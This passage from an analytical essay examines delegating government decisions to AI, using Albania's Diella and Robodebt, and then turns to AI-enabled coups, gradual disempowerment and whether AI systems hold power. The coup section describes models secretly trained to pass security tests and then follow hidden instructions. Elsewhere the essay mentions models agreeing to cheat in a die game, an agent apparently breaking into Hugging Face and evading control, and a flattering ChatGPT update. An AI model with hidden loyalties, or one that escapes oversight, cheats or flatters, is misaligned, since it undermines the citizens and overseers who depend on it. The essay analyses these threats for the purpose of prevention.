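Albania appeared to go furthest in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had been helping people obtain documents on the government's online portal since January. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens.

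The legal change was smaller than the announcement suggested, because formal authority stayed with a politician. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. In October 2025 he announced 83 "children" of Diella, assistants that would take notes for his party's members of parliament and make suggestions to them.

Even if Diella did award contracts, a corrupt company could still bribe the people who write the tender criteria, choose the data and maintain the system. In December 2025, prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts and didn't involve Diella, but they show why a procurement system needs outside auditors who can see its criteria and records.

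### What citizens can't hand over

The decisions discussed so far involve applying rules. Lazar and Cuéllar also ask whether agents could help a democracy make its rules, and they think parts of this work lose their value if people don't do it themselves.

Suppose an agent represented a minority whose members seldom take part in public meetings. It might state their positions accurately, but they still wouldn't have taken part, and nobody else would have had to listen to them. Lazar and Cuéllar call this an "ersatz substitute" for inclusion.

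They make a similar argument about setting an agenda and forming a common will. People who argue with one another may come to consider other people's interests and change what they want. An agent that calculates a compromise between their existing preferences leaves out this change.

The argument is even stronger for the final choice. In any vote, some citizens will lose, and they have reason to accept the result only if they can see how it was reached and challenge it. Anyone can understand a vote count, but very few people could check a large neural network, even with full access to its internal numbers.

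This argument depends on what democracy is for. If it is meant to find out which policy people would support, a good enough prediction might replace a vote. Lazar and Cuéllar see it mainly as a fair way for people to settle conflicts together, and a prediction can't serve that purpose. A sceptic could reply that most citizens already delegate nearly everything to representatives and have little time for meetings. Lazar and Cuéllar accept that democracies need delegation as well as participation. But voters can remove a representative, and they know roughly what she does.

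A system that helps people deliberate can also set part of their agenda. One example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question, and the system drafts statements that the group might share. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, the system revises it, and the members make the final choice. But before they see a draft, the system generates several candidates, predicts how each member would rank them and keeps the one with the best predicted result.

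### Agents on the citizen's side

Agents could also give citizens more power in disputes with officials. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine agents that shield people, for instance from surveillance, and assert their rights. Community groups could use agents to represent their members in decisions that the groups now lack the staff to take part in.

An AI advocate could have helped someone with a Robodebt notice by collecting her payslips, calculating her income for each fortnight and drafting an appeal within minutes. If thousands of people had used such agents, a legal aid group might have noticed that the notices shared the same error.

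An agent that appeals on people's behalf would have limits. Most of the tribunal's rulings against averaging were unpublished, so the agent couldn't have cited them. Winning more appeals would have changed little while the department ignored the results. An agency that received ten times as many appeals might also automate its replies, so that agents handled both sides and no official learned anything. And the people who most need an advocate may be the least able to get a good one. A public service or a legal aid group could provide one, but an advocate run by the benefits agency would have the same problem as a platform agent.

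### What makes public delegation legitimate

Lazar argues that power exercised through algorithms can be justified if it serves a justified end, follows a legitimate procedure and is held by someone with the authority to use it. To meet these conditions, a government agency that makes decisions about individuals needs the authority to make them, and it has to give reasons and allow appeals.

An automated system has authority when the law permits the rule it applies and a named official is responsible for that rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked this authority because ministers approved a description of the scheme that left out the rule. The decree on Diella, Albania's AI minister, meets at least the second condition by naming the prime minister.

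Reasons for an automated decision have to be specific enough for the person affected to dispute them. "The system gave you a high risk score" isn't enough, because it doesn't tell them which fact to correct. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language how their automated decisions work, that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a body audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations in 2023, according to UTS (2023), but Chaney wrote in April 2026 that the promised legal framework still didn't exist.

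An appeal has to reach a person who can change the outcome, not just run the system again. If the rule is at fault, the appeal also has to affect the rule. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) asks how people would discover that automation was to blame and how one person's review could lead to changes for everyone.

The royal commission proposed publishing important tribunal rulings and alerting senior officials to them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judgment that the government could have avoided the hardship Robodebt caused by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. A stricter duty follows from that judgment. An agency that loses on a point of law would have to correct the system for everyone or ask a higher court to decide. Robodebt might have ended in 2017 under that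 duty.

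## Could widespread delegation leave power with a few people or with AI systems?

Officials sometimes object to improper orders, as a few did over Robodebt, but AI agents that replaced them might not. Two arguments go much further. One is that a small group could seize power because it no longer needs other people's cooperation. The other is that governments and companies could gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them, even if nobody seizes power.

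### When leaders no longer need people to obey

Rulers depend on many other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers and police were slow to follow orders, citizens obstructed them, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens and the reluctance of the soldiers and police with making the quick vote possible.

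Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed help from many people, who might refuse or raise the alarm.
2. AI systems become able to do these people's work, including that of soldiers and officials.
3. Leaders replace enough of them with systems that are loyal only to those leaders.
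4. The leaders can then take power without persuading anyone else.

The loyalty may be open, as when a head of state commands military systems that obey nobody else. It may also be secret, since the people who run an AI project could train systems that pass the army's security tests and later follow hidden instructions. A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design to build up power until they can act.

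Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and real soldiers' choices aren't independent because they watch what other soldiers do, but a plot is still generally safer when fewer people have to go along with it.

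AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so whether they all refuse or all obey could depend on how well the model was trained. In the die game, AI models agreed to cheat far more often than human agents did. Cheating for cents is very different from helping with a coup, but developers probably can't assume that a model will refuse unless they train it to.

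The third step looks weakest because the plotters would have to replace people across the armed forces, the police and the government before courts or rivals stopped them. Meanwhile, many of the people who stood to lose would still be in their jobs. Insiders at an AI company might need to replace far fewer people, but their plan depends on another doubtful assumption, that one project gets well ahead of all the others and stays there.

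Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company couldn't give someone control of all those systems.

### When institutions stop depending on people

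Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no plot. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, for example, income and payroll taxes provide most of the federal government's revenue, so the government loses money if its people become poor. The argument runs as follows:

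1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and they can't function without human work and thought.
2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more tasks. Competition pushes organisations to use it, including those that would rather not.
3. People lose influence as their work loses value. A strike matters less, workers have less to spend, and a government can raise its money from AI companies instead.
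4. These losses reinforce one another. Those who own the new wealth can use it to influence politics, and both wealth and politics shape the culture in which people decide what to demand.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the change, even if they want to.

Every AI system in this account might do exactly what its owner asks. A perfectly loyal agent makes its owner's business more efficient, which pressures competitors to replace their own staff, and agent advocates wouldn't prevent this. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that technical safeguards in individual models can't solve a problem that comes from the structure of markets, and point to competition policy and labour protections instead.

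The third step is less certain than it sounds, because people who do little paid work can still have influence. Pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite decades of large oil revenues, though several other oil-rich states have never become one. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests timing matters. People may need to secure a share of AI's profits while their work still gives them bargaining power.

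But the argument is weakest at its last step, where a loss of influence becomes permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three changes that have to happen before people are permanently disempowered: AI systems take over consequential decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and people lose every realistic way of regaining it. Delegation alone establishes only the first. People may still have the right to decide, other systems or staff they could use instead, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

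Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting can continue after it stops giving people much control. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, voters could keep formal authority but lose real authority. Suppose one AI system drafts a budget, another summarises it for legislators and a third explains it to the public. The legislators would still vote, and the public could still vote them out, but hardly anyone would know enough to propose a different budget.

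People may not resist losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, because disempowered people could remain alive and prosperous. Comfortable people might have little reason to demand their influence back until they disagreed with something important. By then, the institutions they would need might no longer work.

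### Does concentrated power have to end in catastrophe?

Power over AI is already concentrated, since nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' catalogue rely on three families of models. An expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey pointed out that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. But a company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and a very valuable company may still have to obey a court. Concentration becomes catastrophic only if those who hold power can also stop everyone else from taking it away.

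Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about how quickly AI is improving. They define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G = capability − control

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them, G, widens. That doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. A constant gap may also already be dangerous. G can't be calculated, because nobody has a common unit for capability and control, but the formula shows why rising test scores alone don't establish that control is being lost.

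In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question how fast society will change. Kapoor also co-wrote the case for agent advocates. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which presumably include much of governing. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence will follow. They want institutional reform, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

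Slow adoption gives courts, unions and voters time to respond. Agents' tiny share of Stripe's payments over the Black Friday weekend suggests that adoption is slow, at least in shopping. Slow adoption makes it harder to carry out any coup that requires armies and ministries to replace their staff quickly. It offers less protection against a few insiders with exclusive access to a powerful system, because they don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

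It only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, who already assume that change will be gradual. Extra time helps only if institutions notice the problem and act on it. Australian officials had evidence of Robodebt's errors before the scheme began, but it went ahead.

### Can an AI system hold power itself?

In a coup, power ends up with a few people. Lazar thinks an AI system could also hold power itself. In his view, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, A could do otherwise, and nobody else effectively controls A. These conditions don't require A to be conscious or morally responsible.

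A system that only applies rules somebody else wrote is a tool, and the people who put it in place have the power. But if a system learned its behaviour, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, Lazar thinks the system itself may have power. Some cases from earlier sections show how the test works:

| System | Can it substantially affect people? | Could it do otherwise? | Is it outside anyone's effective control? |
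|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's income averaging | Yes | No, it applied a fixed rule | No, officials could have stopped it |
| An agent shopping under a signed $800 mandate | Somewhat | Yes | No, the shop's software enforces the limit and the user can end the mandate |
| A popular chatbot | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Apparently, for several days |

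Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. Whether he is right depends on what "effective control" means. No company directs each of its chatbot's answers, but companies can often notice a problem and correct it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A great many people received flattering answers before OpenAI withdrew the update days later.

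Control seems better understood as a matter of degree, which depends on how quickly and easily people can notice and reverse a system's mistakes. On this view, a system can gain power even if its software never changes. A hospital that starts using an agent to schedule operations can switch it off the next day. If the hospital then dismisses its schedulers, switching the agent off may mean cancelling operations, so managers will tolerate more problems with the agent than they would have at first.

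Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further than Lazar. They argue that certain advanced AI systems are "de facto centers of power" and should count as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They are describing what these systems do and don't claim that the systems are persons. Policymakers already treat companies as actors without assuming that companies have human qualities.

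Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues complain that lawmakers keep fitting AI into older categories. Regulators who treat AI as a product test it for safety before it goes on sale, while those who treat it as a platform protect individual users' rights. Either approach could miss a system that harms no one in particular but changes how a whole population gets its information. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among all four actors, much as a constitution divides power between branches of government.

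Many of their examples show only that AI systems have large effects. They mention systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans. But a bank can usually change or drop its loan software, so the bank has the power under Lazar's test. Unlike an AI system, a company also has assets, and a court can order it to pay the people it harms.

Treating AI as a separate actor could also help the companies behind it avoid blame, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Calling AI a tool avoids this problem, but it can make people assume that somebody is in control when nobody is. Courts can hold a company liable for a system it could no longer stop, so they don't have to choose between the two descriptions.

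Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to hold power. In Lazar's account, only agents, meaning parties capable of acting, can hold power, and social structures give some agents power over others. In a fiercely competitive economy, people could lose influence while every AI system stayed under its owner's control and every owner felt unable to act differently.

### What 272 experts expect

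Experts were already divided on this before agents became common. In a canvass Elon University published in 2023, 56% of participating experts thought AI systems in 2035 would not be designed to let people easily control most technology-related decisions. The other 44% said they hoped or expected that the systems would be. Combining hopes with expectations probably overstates the group's optimism.

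Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about.

One of these risks was the loss of human agency and autonomy. The definition includes people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which could make people feel disempowered or lose mental abilities. Of the 272 experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk. Another risk, power centralisation, covers the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI.

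| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | Chance if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | Not among the five most severe risks | Between about 5% and 10% |

The range for loss of human agency is inferred from the fact that, with precautions, the experts put all 24 risks at 5% or more and only five others stayed above 10%. The 18% estimate for power centralisation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns of 23.5% of all the experts, behind only weapons and cyberattacks.

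These figures are for catastrophic harm, which need not involve a permanent loss of human control. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. A single accident that expensive would qualify, even if people were fully in control again the next week. Experts may also overestimate the risks they study. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting did.

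In the comments, one expert imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools owned by the same two companies, weakening people's critical thinking and increasing the companies' influence. This scenario combines the two arguments, because people gradually become dependent and a few owners benefit. Another expert feared that society would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to "just turn it off".

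Members of the panel disagreed about who should prevent a loss of agency. One said users were primarily responsible, because the safeguards depend on how well people judge what to delegate. Another said the primary responsibility lay with developers of general-purpose AI, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. For most risks, the panel considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible.

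MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, calls this mismatch a "responsibility gap". Developers and governments have the control that was missing in the gap Matthias described, but if they don't act, other people will suffer most of the harm.

### The November 2026 dispute over superintelligent AI

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than any human. Axios started the dispute on November 25 with *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, which reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such power, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

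OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI system governing society is very different from one completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

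The two sides were partly answering different questions. Someone can predict that people will hand over power and still not want that to happen. Anthropic's response about Claude concerns an AI system that resists control, but the employees were reportedly talking about people who give up control willingly. "Humans in charge" is also vague, because programmers who approve nearly every request from their coding agents are still formally in charge of them.

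Amodei's distinction works well for a self-driving car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can go back to driving. Herrmann and colleagues' proofs also support it, because their conditions for delegating a narrow task are much easier to meet than those for delegating every decision.

Many decisions fall somewhere between driving and governing. An agent that allocates hospital beds completes a task, but it also decides whose need comes first. If an agency delegates the allocation of beds this year, ambulances the next and budgets the year after, it may hand over much of its governing without anyone having proposed that. Kulveit and colleagues fear roughly this outcome, and neither side's position, as reported, addresses it.

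There is a serious case for handing some important decisions to AI systems. If more patients survived when an AI system allocated hospital beds, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths. That would justify delegating the decisions for as long as the system makes them better, but not giving up the ability to take back control. People who lose out would also still need a way to challenge the decisions.

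### What evidence would favour each view

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people could observe over the next few years.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group could seize power | One office controls AI systems that have replaced whole military units, or auditors find a secret loyalty in a model already in use | Governments use several independent suppliers, and models reliably refuse unlawful orders in outside tests |
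| Institutions could stop serving people | People's work loses value, and governments then cut support for them despite repeated votes against the cuts | People's work loses value, but voters win a larger share of AI's profits |
| AI systems hold power themselves | Operators want to stop or change a system and find that they can't | Operators regularly reverse a system's behaviour quickly and cheaply |
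| AI remains a tool, and institutions set the pace | Agencies can switch their agents off and keep working, and successful appeals change the rules | Agencies know that a system is making serious errors but can't do without it |

Some of this evidence is easy to misread. A few years without a coup would be weak evidence against a danger that is unlikely in any one year. A fall in wages as a share of national income would not show that workers had lost political power, because they might still be able to vote for a government that reversed the fall.

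Deliberate tests could provide better evidence sooner. A benefits agency could switch off its agents for a day each year to see whether its staff can still assess claims. If they couldn't, the agency would learn how dependent it had become while some staff still remembered how to do the work.
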